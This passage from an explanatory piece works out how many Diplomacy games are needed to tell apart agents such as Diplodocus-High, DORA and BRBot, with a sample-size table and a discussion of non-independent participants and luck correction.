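To compare two agents that each play n games, the standard error of the difference is 28 × √(2/n). Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. For a difference of 4 points, the standard error therefore has to be 2, which gives

n = 2 × (28/2)² ≈ 400 games per agent.

| Difference between the agents | Games per agent to reach two standard errors |
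|---|---|
| 14 points | about 33 |
| 8 points | about 100 |
| 4 points | about 400 |
| 2 points | about 1,600 |

The tournament had enough games to separate Diplodocus-High from DORA but not from BRBot. Suppose the true difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is 4 points. Playing about 800 games in total, each with six people, would give only about a 50% chance of measuring a difference of at least two standard errors, and that is already four times as many games as the whole tournament. Raising the chance to 80% would take nearly 800 games for each agent.

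These figures are probably optimistic. The tournament's 62 participants filled 1,200 seats, an average of about 19 each, so the games weren't fully independent. A hundred more games with the same participants would provide less evidence about people in general than a hundred with new ones.

Correcting for luck can reduce the number of games a test needs. In DORA's 13 two-player games as France, correcting for the agent's own random choices lowered the standard error from 12 points to 7. Without the correction, the team would have needed about three times as many games for the same precision. The saving would probably be smaller with seven players, because six other people's choices add luck that this correction doesn't remove. It would also be smaller for an agent like Diplodocus, which nearly always picks its best move and so has little randomness to correct.

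A trainer who can run only a few games can still learn a lot by reading them, as the expert reviews of DORA's games showed.
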